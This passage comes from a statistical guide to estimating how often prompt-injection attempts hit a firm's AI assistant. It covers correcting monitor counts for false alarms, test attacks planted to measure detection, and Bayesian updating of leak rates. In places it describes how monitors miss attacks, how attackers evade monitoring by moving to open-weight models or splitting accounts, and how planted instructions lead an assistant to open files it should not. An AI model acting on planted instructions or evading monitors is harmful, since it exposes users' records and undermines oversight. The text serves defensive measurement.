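If the true prevalence and the false positive rate are both 0.1% and the detection rate is 90%, the measured prevalence is about 0.19%. That is 90% too high, and roughly half of the apparent violations are false. With perfect detection, the measured figure would be almost double the true one. Missed violations can lower the figure only by the share missed, here 10%. False positives can raise it without any such limit, because there are more harmless items for each real violation when violations are rarer. At a prevalence of 0.01%, with the same error rates, the measured figure would be about eleven times the true one. Dobi and colleagues therefore design their instructions to the model mainly to keep false positives down.

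A random sample of 10,000 items at 0.1% prevalence contains only about ten violations, so their method samples likely violations more heavily. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score, and the system draws items with probability proportional to the score times the item's number of views. It also adds a small constant to each score so that items that look safe can still be selected. After labelling, it divides each item's contribution by the item's probability of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much. The risk scores can therefore direct the labelling effort without biasing the estimate.

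In three policy areas, this put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as drawing by views alone. The scores do not have to be very accurate. When Dobi and colleagues made them much less accurate in a simulation, the interval around the estimate became 63% wider, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. Relying on the scores too heavily, however, makes the estimate less precise. Raising them to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as with the plain scores, because a few items with tiny selection probabilities received very large weights.

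Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. The firm's false positive rate of 0.2% is two-thirds of the 0.3% share it flagged, so its raw count is unusable without correction.

### When a monitor misses most problems or flags nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model judged each conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it passed. They ran generated conversations through the system and compared the gate's decisions with a human review of the full transcripts. They were looking for service faults, such as orders placed without a clear confirmation, rather than attacks.

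In one batch, the gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found, or 22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%. Pooled across batches, it caught about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged nothing.

The model flagged more possible problems than these figures suggest. It wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs in 220 conversations, but nobody had connected the notes to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule. A better model would not have improved the results with the same gate. The firm should therefore measure detection where it counts alerts, after every filter and threshold.

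If a gate catches 20% of conversations that have a problem, raises no false alarms and flags 10% of all conversations, then about 50% of conversations have a problem. Zhang and colleagues offer this sort of calculation only as a rough illustration. Their detection rate is for recurring problems, but the calculation requires a rate for individual conversations.

If the gate flags nothing and its false positive rate is zero, the correction formula gives zero whether the detection rate is 80% or 2%. If the false positive rate is above zero, the formula gives a negative number. The count would be the same if there were no attacks or if the monitor missed them all. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested caught 76% of hijacked sessions in the collection that supplied its training data, but none of the 2,294 in a second collection.

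Only outside evidence can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the firm inserts test attacks and the monitor catches 80% of them but flags nothing else in a million conversations. Then there were probably fewer than four real attempts similar to the tests. If the firm's actual monitor raised no alerts for a month, however, it must have stopped working or changed, because a false positive rate of 0.2% should produce about 2,000 false alarms even if nobody attacks.

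### Measuring the two error rates

The easiest first step is to review a random sample of alerts. If people read 300 of the 3,000 flagged conversations and judge 100 to be real attempts, precision is about 33%. About 2,000 of the alerts are then false alarms, out of almost a million harmless conversations, so the false positive rate is 0.2%. But the alerts contain no information about the attacks that the monitor missed.

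To find the attempts the monitor missed, people also have to read unflagged conversations chosen at random. If the monitor missed 251 attempts, a sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain two or three on average, with an 8% chance of containing none. If reviewers found none, they could still estimate an upper limit. By a standard rule of thumb, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of missed attempts would be three divided by the sample size, or about 300 missed attempts for the month. The firm could learn more from the same effort by using Pinterest's method, choosing suspicious-looking conversations more often and giving each one less weight.

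Human reviewers also miss targets, especially when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews research on airport baggage screening, which shows that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. Attempts are even rarer in the firm's unflagged traffic, where about one conversation in 4,000 contains one. When two people in the coffee study independently read the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on only 8.

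Known test cases give a more direct measure of detection. Many airports project stored images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and record how often screeners spot them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one airport caught 88% of these images. The firm can do the same by feeding documents with harmless planted instructions into the assistant's normal traffic and counting how many the monitor flags. It must then remove these cases from the monthly total, or 160 detected tests would look like about 200 extra attacks.

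A weakness of this method is that the planted cases can look unrealistic. Screeners judged that 34% of the projected images looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Planted instructions copied from public lists may be similarly easy to catch, particularly if the monitor's developers trained it on the same lists. When people do the monitoring, testing can also change how well they perform. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that inserted cases make people better at finding rare targets, so the measured detection rate may hold only while the tests continue.

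### Carrying the uncertainty into the result

An estimate of 1,253 attempts looks exact because the formula treats both error rates as known. Suppose the firm measured its false positive rate on 10,000 harmless conversations, of which the monitor flagged 20, and its detection rate on 200 test attacks, of which it caught 160. Dobi and colleagues give an approximate formula for the uncertainty in the corrected prevalence, P:

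variance of P ≈ [variance of flagged share + P² × variance of detection rate + (1 − P)² × variance of false positive rate] ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)².

When attacks are rare, P² is close to zero and (1 − P)² is close to one, so uncertainty about the false positive rate carries over almost fully to the estimate, and uncertainty about the detection rate adds very little.

Monte Carlo simulation gives a similar answer without the algebra. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, redraws the flagged share and both error rates 10,000 times, within the variation expected for samples of their size, and applies the correction to each draw. For the firm, the same method gives a 90% interval of about 300 to 2,100 attempts. Most of the width comes from the 20 false alarms, which could easily have been 13 or 28 in another sample. The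 million monitored conversations add almost no uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the same point about AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, that once there is enough traffic, only the human-labelled sample limits precision.

The firm can get a much more precise estimate by reviewing a sample of this month's alerts. If 100 of 300 sampled alerts are real, the monitor caught about 1,000 attempts, and dividing by the detection rate of 80% gives 1,250. The 90% interval is now about 1,100 to 1,400, although people have read only 300 conversations. It is narrower because the sample contains 200 false positives, while the 10,000 harmless conversations contained only 20. The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful when the firm cannot review current alerts, perhaps for privacy reasons, and has to rely on error rates from an earlier check.

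Even the narrower interval accounts only for sampling error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the labelled cases and the real ones can bias a corrected estimate without showing up in its diagnostics. If real attackers use tricks that the firm's tests lack, the monitor might catch only 40% of their attempts, and the true number of attempts would be about 2,500 a month. The firm can allow for this by using a wider range for the detection rate than the test results alone would justify. A range of 40% to 85% would give roughly 1,200 to 2,500 attempts a month.

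## Why a change in the counts may not be a change in the threat

Suppose that a month later the firm's monitor flags 4,500 of a million conversations instead of 3,000. Someone will want to report that attacks are up by half. But the number of real attacks among the flags is a product of three things:

attempts × visibility × detection rate.

Visibility is the share of attempts that appear in the data the monitor checks. A monitor that checks chat messages but not attached documents, for example, cannot flag instructions hidden in a document. False alarms also add to the count. A rise in any of these would raise the count, and the count alone is not enough to tell which one rose.

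If the monitor and the harmless traffic are unchanged, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an estimate of about 3,133 attempts from 4,500 flags, 2.5 times the previous month's 1,253. Attempts rise by a much larger proportion than flags because about 2,000 flags are false alarms in both months, so nearly all of the 1,500 extra flags come from real attempts.

Now suppose that the supplier updated the monitor between the two months, and the update raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.35%. The same 4,500 flags then imply about 1,255 attempts, which is no change from the first month. The supplier could easily miss such a shift, because a test on 1,000 harmless conversations would produce three or four false alarms instead of two.

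A better detection rate could also explain the rise. If the monitor was catching 80% of attempts, catching all of them would add only about 250 flags. But if it was catching 40%, there were already about 2,500 attempts a month, and an update that caught nearly all of them would raise the flags to 4,500. Wider visibility could have the same effect. With a steady 3,133 attempts a month, the count would rise from 3,000 to 4,500 if 40% of them were visible to the monitor in the first month and all of them in the second.

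### A year of banned accounts

AI providers have the same problem when they count people who misuse their models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. An account entered the study only if Anthropic's automated safeguards or investigators found it and Anthropic knew enough about the user's activities to match them to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

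The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. If the accounts were split about evenly between the two periods, chance alone would rarely move the share by more than about seven points. However, a large sample does not correct for selection, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

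For selection alone to explain the rise in the share of riskier accounts from 33% to 56%, a riskier attacker's chance of entering the study, relative to a low-risk one's, would have had to grow about 2.5 times. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 riskier attackers use the model in each period. If 20% of both groups enter the study in the first period, it contains 200 low-risk accounts and 100 riskier ones, so 33% are riskier. If 16% of the low-risk group and 40% of the riskier group enter in the second, it contains 160 and 200, so 56% are riskier. That is a large change in selection for one year. Investigators learning what dangerous accounts look like might have caused much of the rise, but probably not all of it.

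Guru and colleagues also report that attackers' use of AI for account discovery (looking for valid accounts inside a network) rose by 8.9%, while their use of it for phishing fell by 8.6%. This fits their view that attackers are applying AI at later stages of an attack. But these figures come from the same accounts, so the same change in selection could have produced them. The score also depends on how much the model helped, and Anthropic released more capable models during the year, so someone who made identical requests in both periods might have scored higher in the second. That would be a real increase in danger, although the attackers would be no more numerous or skilled.

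The study establishes that at least 54 attackers used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network) and at least 560 used it to develop malware. It cannot establish how many attackers there were, what share of all malicious users were high-risk, or what people did with other companies' models. Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they support this with the rise in share from 33% to 56%, which could happen even if the number fell.

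A repeat of the study would be hard to compare with this one because Anthropic has used the findings to update the software that detects the highest-risk users. The software should now find more of these users even if their number stays the same.

### Why the number of techniques was a poor guide

Security teams often judge how dangerous attackers are by how many techniques they use. Among the 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, although the share of riskier accounts rose sharply. The number of techniques also differed little by skill, averaging about 16 for the least skilled attackers and about 20 for the most skilled, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of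 AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. The group was unusual because it had built software that let the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human direction. ATT&CK has no entry for that, so counting entries could not have revealed it. A firm that counts suspicious actions per session may have the same problem, since an attacker can do serious damage with a few ordinary-looking steps.

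Still, the risk score is Anthropic's judgement, not a record of damage. How accounts were selected may also have weakened the correlation between the number of techniques and risk. An account could enter the study because its user tried many techniques and left plenty of detail, or because one alarming act led to a thorough investigation. Accounts that did little and looked harmless are mostly missing, and including them would probably strengthen the correlation.

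### What providers publish

Providers also publish individual cases, which they select for interest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Such cases are good evidence that a kind of misuse can happen, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it does. The same caution applies to public incident databases, which contain only what somebody noticed and chose to report.

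Several attackers in these cases used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and one political hacking campaign ran for a month entirely on such keys. This misuse appears under the key owner's name, so a count of malicious accounts could omit it or wrongly include the victim's account.

Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious cyber activity in the period on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. It says that safeguards greatly reduce what the models will do for attackers, which may well explain the finding. But limited access to the models would also reduce misuse, and Anthropic would still have found none if its monitors had missed what occurred.

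The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on investigations at victims' organisations as well as on use of Google's own model, Gemini. The group found criminals with an attack program for a previously unknown software flaw, and concluded with high confidence that they had used AI to develop the program. It did not believe that they had used Gemini, so Gemini's logs would probably have contained no trace of the work. The analysts inferred the use of AI partly from the style of the code and an invented severity score. A count that relies on such clues misses AI-written programs that lack them.

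Google's November report describes what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack run by AI from start to finish without human involvement, though they can only know that it is the first anyone found. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) also reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. If exploited zero-days came to light independently at a steady rate of 11 per month, the probability of seeing 22 or more in a month would be about 0.2%. Chance is a poor explanation for the August count, even allowing for the possibility that August was singled out because its count was high.

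More attacks and better detection both remain possible causes. Otto reports that the automated tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. If attackers replaced quiet manual methods with noisy automated ones, investigators would find more attacks even if the number carried out stayed the same.

Harm can also rise less than attempts do, even when the rise in attempts is real. In October, the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws. Within days, hundreds of programs that supposedly exploited those flaws appeared. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated. An analyst who counted them all and assumed last year's success rate would have greatly overestimated the danger.

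### When attackers move out of view

Attackers also react to being watched. They may change their behaviour to avoid what a monitor is built to detect, which lowers the detection rate. They may split one operation across many accounts, which raises the number of accounts counted but makes each one look less serious. Or they may move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

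*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why developers cannot monitor people who use open-weight models. A developer can watch users, block requests and ban accounts only while it controls access to the model. Once it has published the model's parameters, people can remove the safeguards and run copies that nobody else sees.

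Moving to an open-weight model means using a somewhat weaker one. AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, a newer model, in October 2026. The gap in general ability is smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was at a level that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The AISI and Barry figures are better guides to cyber risk, although AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

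A model half a year behind can still be useful to an attacker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. The automated operation in Google's November report used locally hosted models alongside leading commercial ones, so at least some attackers already work partly where providers can't see them.

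Suppose 1,000 attackers use a provider's model and its monitor catches 60% of them, or 600. After the provider bans some accounts, 400 attackers switch to open-weight models, and the monitor still catches 60% of the remaining 600, or 360. The provider's count has fallen by 40% although nobody has stopped attacking. Some of those 400 may be less effective with a weaker model, so the bans could still have reduced harm, but the provider cannot tell from the count by how much.

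How a move to open-weight models affects the firm's estimate depends on the threat. A planted instruction passes through the firm's assistant whichever model the attacker used to write it, so the move does not hide the attempt. For AI-assisted fraud against the firm's staff, however, a fall in a provider's published bans may not mean that the threat has fallen.

### Comparing explanations for the same rise

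To choose between explanations, the firm can ask how probable its data would be if each one were true. The flag count alone doesn't help, because 4,500 flags are about equally probable under every explanation. The firm needs data that would be more probable under some explanations than under others.

A firm can get such data by running a frozen copy of the old monitor beside the new one. The copy reads the same traffic and records what it would have flagged, but blocks nothing. The firm can also review a random sample of the live monitor's alerts. Together, these two checks can distinguish between four explanations for the rise in the firm's counts.

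| Explanation | Flags from the frozen copy | Real share of the live monitor's alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts rose 2.5 times | about 4,500 | about 56% |
| Harmless traffic changed and now triggers more false alarms | about 4,500 | about 22% |
| The update causes more false alarms | about 3,000 | about 22% |
| The update catches attacks that the old version missed | about 3,000 | about 56% |

Suppose the frozen copy flags about 3,000 conversations, and reviewers find that 10 of 20 sampled alerts are real. The frozen copy's count practically rules out the explanations that would have raised it to 4,500. If the update catches more attacks, 56% of alerts would be real, and the probability of finding exactly 10 real alerts in the sample would be about 15%. If the update causes more false alarms, 22% would be real, and the probability would be about 0.45%. The sample is therefore about 34 times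 as probable under the first explanation as under the second.

The firm should then conclude that there were about 2,500 attempts in both months. The threat has not grown, but the earlier estimate of 1,253 attempts was about half the true figure. The experts' estimate of 2 leaks a year need not change, but it would then mean that about one attempt in 15,000 succeeds, instead of one in 7,500.

A change in the counts often has more than one cause. If a frozen copy flagged 3,750 conversations, about half of the rise probably came from the traffic and half from the update. The firm should also be suspicious of any explanation that fits every result. "Attackers are getting cleverer" could explain a rise in flags, because there are more attacks, or a fall, because the monitor misses them, so neither result is much evidence for it.

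A frozen copy of the monitor misses more attacks as attackers change their methods, so its count may fall only because it is out of date. It may also stop working if it relies on a model that the supplier withdraws. And it cannot distinguish new attackers from old ones who try again after the stricter live monitor blocks them.

### Change logs and independent signals

Keeping a log of every change to the monitor takes much less work. The log should record the date of each new version, threshold, rule and data source, along with changes to the assistant itself. If flags jump on the day of an update, the timing is strong evidence that the update caused the jump. A wave of attacks that began on a random day of the month would coincide with the update about one time in thirty, whereas a jump caused by the update would do so almost every time. The log helps less when the rise is gradual or several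 changes happen together, and it will miss changes that a supplier makes without telling anyone.

The firm can also check data that do not depend on the monitor. Suppose its access records show an average of eight sessions a month in which a planted instruction made the assistant open files it had no reason to open. If attempts had risen to 2.5 times their previous level and succeeded as often as before, the firm should expect about 20 such sessions a month. The probability of seeing exactly nine in a month is about 12% if the average is still eight and about 0.3% if it has risen to 20. Seeing nine would therefore be good evidence that attempts had not risen that much.

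The comparison fails if the success rate changed at the same time, perhaps because the firm restricted which files the assistant can open. It also fails if the two signals are less independent than they look. Two monitors that use the same incomplete log will both miss whatever the log omits, and two trained on the same examples will tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement between such monitors is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

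### Estimating unseen attacks from overlap

The overlap between what two detectors catch can also help estimate how many attacks both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the text monitor catches 1,000 real attempts, a separate detector that watches the assistant's behaviour catches 500, and 400 attempts appear in both lists. The text monitor therefore caught 400 of the 500 attempts that the other detector found, or 80%. If it caught 80% of all attempts too, the total is

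1,000 × 500 ÷ 400 = 1,250.

Between them the detectors caught 1,100 different attempts, so about 150 escaped both. Before making this estimate, the firm must remove false alarms and match records of the same attempt. Errors in either step distort the overlap, and when the numbers are small, a slight change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. If the detectors caught 20 and 10 attempts, an overlap of three would give an estimated total of 67, and an overlap of five would give 40.

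The calculation assumes that an attempt caught by one detector is no more likely than any other to be caught by the second. In practice, some attempts are easier for both to catch. Suppose there are 1,000 crude attempts and 1,000 subtle ones. The text monitor catches 90% of the crude attempts and 10% of the subtle ones, and the other detector catches 45% and 5%. They again catch 1,000 and 500 attempts, with 410 in common, so the formula gives about 1,220 instead of 2,000. Detectors that specialise in different attacks cause the opposite error, because they catch too few of the same attempts and the estimate comes out too high.

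In the coffee study, one reader found 15 defective conversations and the other found 9, with 8 in common. The formula gives a total of about 17, only one more than the 16 the readers found between them. But both readers probably noticed the same obvious faults, so 17 is better treated as a minimum. An overlap estimate also leaves out anything that neither detector could have seen, such as an instruction in a type of file that neither reads.

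## Updating likelihood from incident counts

The firm can estimate from its corrected counts that there are more than a thousand attempts a month. But its risk estimate is about leaks, and the experts expect only two a year. The firm might learn of one leak or none in six months, so it needs a way to update its estimate from very small numbers without reading too much into them.

### The gamma-Poisson model

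Bayes' rule takes the prior belief in each possible leak rate and multiplies it by the probability of what actually happened if that rate were true. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If leaks happen independently at a steady rate of λ a year, the number in t years follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k leaks is

(λt)^k × e^(−λt) ÷ k!

The experts' belief follows a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, written Gamma(a, b). It gives each rate a weight proportional to

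λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ).

Multiplying the two expressions, and dropping the factors that do not contain λ, gives

λ^(a + k − 1) × e^(−(b + t)λ).

This is another gamma curve. Gamma(a, b) has become Gamma(a + k, b + t), and its mean has moved from a ÷ b to

**(a + k) ÷ (b + t).**

The firm therefore adds the number of leaks it saw to *a* and the number of years it watched, *t*, to *b*. The two parameters act like a past record of *a* leaks in *b* years. The experts' estimate of 2 leaks a year is Gamma(2, 1), so it counts as much as a one-year log with two leaks. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) shows that the new mean is an average of the prior mean and the observed rate, weighted in proportion to *b* and *t*. After six months with no leak, the experts' figure of 2 gets two-thirds of the weight and the observed rate of zero gets one-third, so the mean falls to 1.33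 leaks a year.

The estimate for lost laptops is much narrower. It corresponds to roughly Gamma(270, 135), which is equivalent to 135 years of records, so six months without a loss lowers its mean only from 2 to 1.99 losses a year.

Banks can use the same model for losses from fraud, error and system failure. *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009) starts from a gamma prior and adds each year's count of losses. It defines the second parameter as 1 ÷ b, as some software does. The two versions are identical when b is 1, so an analyst who confuses them would notice nothing wrong with a prior such as Gamma(1, 1) or Gamma(2, 1), but would get wrong answers from the first update onwards.

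### Leaks that nobody notices

The figure of 1.33 assumes that the firm would have noticed every leak. Suppose it would notice only half of them. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) addresses the same problem with tuberculosis in Brazil, where the health system does not record every case. If the true number of cases is Poisson and each case has the same independent chance of being recorded, the recorded number is also Poisson, with a mean equal to the true mean times that chance.

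The firm's six months of noticing half of all leaks are equivalent to three months of noticing every leak, so the effective time is 0.25 years and the posterior is Gamma(2, 1.25). The mean falls only to 1.6 leaks a year, with a 90% interval of about 0.28 to 3.8.

If the firm had confirmed one leak in those six months, the posterior would be Gamma(3, 1.25), with a mean of 2.4 and an interval of about 0.65 to 5.0. Each further leak would add another 0.8 to the mean. If the firm has a suspected leak that it considers 60% likely to be real, it can weight the means for the two cases by their probabilities, which gives 0.6 × 2.4 + 0.4 × 1.6, or about 2.1.

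Stoner and colleagues' model also gives a distribution for the number of unrecorded cases. For the firm, it implies an average of 0.4 unnoticed leaks during the quiet six months and a 31% chance of at least one. Even if the firm reports "no known leaks" to the board, there is therefore a fair chance that someone else already has customers' records.

The firm may discover some of those leaks later. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) notes that organisations often discover data breaches days, months or years after they occur. (IBNR is an insurers' term for losses incurred but not reported.) The most recent months therefore have the lowest detection rate. If the firm would eventually notice 70% of leaks, the same six months will in time count as 0.35 effective years, and the mean would fall to about 1.5 if the firm still found no leaks from those months. A leak discovered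 late belongs in the count for the period when it happened, so the firm has to keep updating the counts for old periods and recalculating the estimate.

### What six quiet months prove

If leaks occur at a rate of λ per year, the probability of noticing none in t effective years is e^(−λt), which drops to 5% when λt is about 3. The rule of three, used earlier for missed attempts, therefore also applies to time. After t effective years with no noticed leaks, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 ÷ t. For the firm's 0.25 effective years, the bound is about 12 leaks a year.

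With a prior that treats every rate as equally plausible, the posterior would be Gamma(1, 0.25), and 95% of that distribution lies below 12 leaks a year. That is far above 3.8, the upper end of the firm's 90% interval. The difference comes entirely from the prior, so most of the reassurance in the firm's estimate comes from the experts. To lower the upper bound to one leak a year without relying on the experts, the firm would need three effective years with no detected leaks, or six calendar years at a 50% detection rate.

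Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same rule to safety tests in which testers try to make a model produce harmful answers. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful answers in 59% of such tests.

Kaur then asks how strongly a clean record favors a harm rate over one twice as high. If the rates are 0.5% and 1%, a run of 520 prompts without harm is about 14 times as probable at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. If they are 0.05% and 0.1%, the same run is only 1.3 times as probable at the lower rate. A clean run is strong evidence for the lower rate only when the higher rate would probably have produced at least one incident.

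For leaks, the corresponding ratio is e raised to the product of the difference in rates and the effective time. The firm would need 2.3 effective years without a recorded leak, or nearly five calendar years, to make a rate of one leak a year ten times as well supported as two. Separating 0.1 a year from 0.2 to the same degree would take 46 calendar years. No firm will run the same assistant for that long, so for very rare leaks it needs evidence other than its incident count.

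### Learning from attempts before a leak occurs

The number of leaks equals the number of attempts times the share that succeed. If attempts rise by a factor of 2.5 and the success rate stays the same, the mean leak rate rises from 1.6 to 4.0 a year, even before any leak has occurred. The distribution scales by the same factor, so the 90% interval becomes about 0.7 to 9.5.

The firm may not yet know whether attempts rose or whether a change to its monitor produced the extra flags. If it considers the two explanations equally likely, its forecast is the average of 4.0 and 1.6, or 2.8, even if almost no one at the firm believes the rate is near 2.8. The figure is suitable for a budget, but the 90% interval for the combined forecast runs from about 0.4 to 7.8, and checking the monitor would move the estimate substantially up or down.

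Leak counts also help show whether attempts really rose. After another six months without a known leak, the mean falls to 2.7 if attempts rose and to 1.3 if they did not. The chance of seeing no known leaks in that period is 44% if attempts rose and 69% if they did not, so seeing none lowers the probability that the rise was real from 50% to 39%. The combined forecast is then about 1.9.

This estimate is weakest in assuming that the extra attempts succeed as often as the old ones. A wave of faulty exploits like those for PHP would add many attempts and few leaks. If the extra attempts succeed only a fifth as often, the rate rises from 1.6 to about 2.1 instead of 4.0. The firm can test the assumption by replaying a sample of the new attempts against a copy of the assistant that holds no real records.

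### Discounting evidence about an older system

After the firm replaces the model behind its assistant, the old incident record is less informative but usually still useful. The firm can keep the old mean but give it less weight. For example, halving both parameters turns Gamma(2, 1.25) into Gamma(1, 0.625), which keeps the mean at 1.6 but widens the 90% interval from 0.28–3.8 to about 0.08–4.8.

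With the discount, new evidence changes the mean more. One noticed leak in the next six months would raise it to 2.3 instead of 2.0, while another six months without a noticed leak would lower it to 1.1 instead of 1.3.

Statisticians call the general method a power prior. *From priors to performance* (2026) traces it to a 2000 paper by Ibrahim and Chen. The analyst raises the probability of the old data to a power between 0 and 1, which shrinks the effective size of the old sample by about the same factor. Halving both parameters gives half weight to the firm's entire record of two leaks in 1.25 years, including the part that the experts imagined.

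This discounting assumes that the change is as likely to have lowered the leak rate as to have raised it. If the firm has also given the assistant new permissions and thinks they double the leak rate, it should double the mean to 3.2 and widen the interval.

How much to discount evidence from a different context is a judgement, and the right discount may be well over half. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, 2026) consider a self-driving car that has operated without failure in winter and now has to operate in summer. They assume that the assessor is 90% sure summer is no more dangerous, and they calculate the lowest confidence in the car's safety that the assessor's few stated beliefs allow. In their worked example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth only about 120 summer ones. The inputs are illustrative and the method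 is cautious by design, so this ratio does not apply generally.

Their old evidence can also raise confidence only so far. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the first 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence from 84% to about 90%, and more would add little, because the remaining doubt is about whether winter is a guide to summer at all. A fixed discount has no such limit. A 20-year record discounted by half still counts as ten years of evidence, which would outweigh anything the firm learned about its new model.

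A firm can limit the weight of its record by discounting it a little every year, even when no change has been announced. If it cuts the weight by a fifth each year and adds half an effective year of new observation, the total can never grow beyond 2.5 effective years. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, build gradual change into the model. They treat the risks from a system's data, hardware and algorithms as hidden quantities that drift slowly, and re-estimate them continually from the system's behaviour. They support the method with theorems and an illustrative example, but not with results from a deployed system, and they acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot show how much of the risk comes from each of the three sources.

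The risk from a weakness may also fall as it ages. Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, fitted a curve to the dates on which 1,362 software flaws entered the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. At the steeper end of the range they recommend, the daily chance of exploitation 90 days after disclosure is about a tenth of the first-day chance. A count from the weeks after a new attack method became public would therefore overstate the rate for the rest of the year.

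### Incidents that come in clusters

The Poisson model assumes that leaks occur independently, but one attacker can cause many. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month of 2025.

If 170 similar firms had pooled their records for that year and found only those 17 incidents, an analyst who treated the incidents as independent and had almost no prior information would estimate 0.1 incidents per firm per year, with a 90% interval of about 0.06 to 0.14. But one attacker caused all 17. If the next attacker hits as many firms, the evidence supports a rate anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.3. The central estimate is still 0.1, but the interval is almost four times as wide.

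Incidents can share a cause even when the attackers are different. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) gives the example of a newly discovered flaw in widely used software, and represents it by letting the Poisson rate vary at random. Another common remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which allows counts to vary more than a Poisson distribution does. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used it for 6,639 AI incidents, in a Bayesian model that also corrects for misclassified reports. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* cites earlier work which found that the number of data breaches follows a negative binomial distribution, while the number of breaches of more than 500,000 records fits the simpler Poisson. A firm concerned mainly with very large breaches may therefore lose little accuracy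 by using the Poisson model.

Within the firm, the main danger is counting one campaign several times. If an attacker uses the same planted instruction to extract records in four conversations, counting four leaks raises the mean to 4.8 a year, while counting one raises it to 2.4. The 2.4 figure is right if the experts meant separate campaigns by "2 a year", in which case the extra records belong in the estimate of impact. The firm can also double count less obviously, by adding last year's log to the prior when the experts already knew about last year's leak as they gave their estimate.

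Clustering also makes a period with no noticed leaks less informative. If leaks occur independently at an average of 2 a year and half are noticed, the probability of noticing none in six months is 61%. If leaks come in groups of four, with one group every two years on average, the yearly mean is the same but that probability is 79%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when successive runs of a program may depend on one another, a record with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence in its reliability than a record with a few. If each result largely repeats the one before, a thousand successes in a row provide little more evidence than one success, whereas isolated failures are evidence that the results do not simply repeat.

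### A prior that is too confident

With so few leaks to count, the posterior depends heavily on the weight of the prior. All three priors below have a mean of 2 leaks a year, and the firm again notices half of all leaks.

| Prior | Imagined record | Mean after six months, no leak noticed | Mean after six months, one leak noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(0.5, 0.25) | 3 months | 1.0 | 3.0 |
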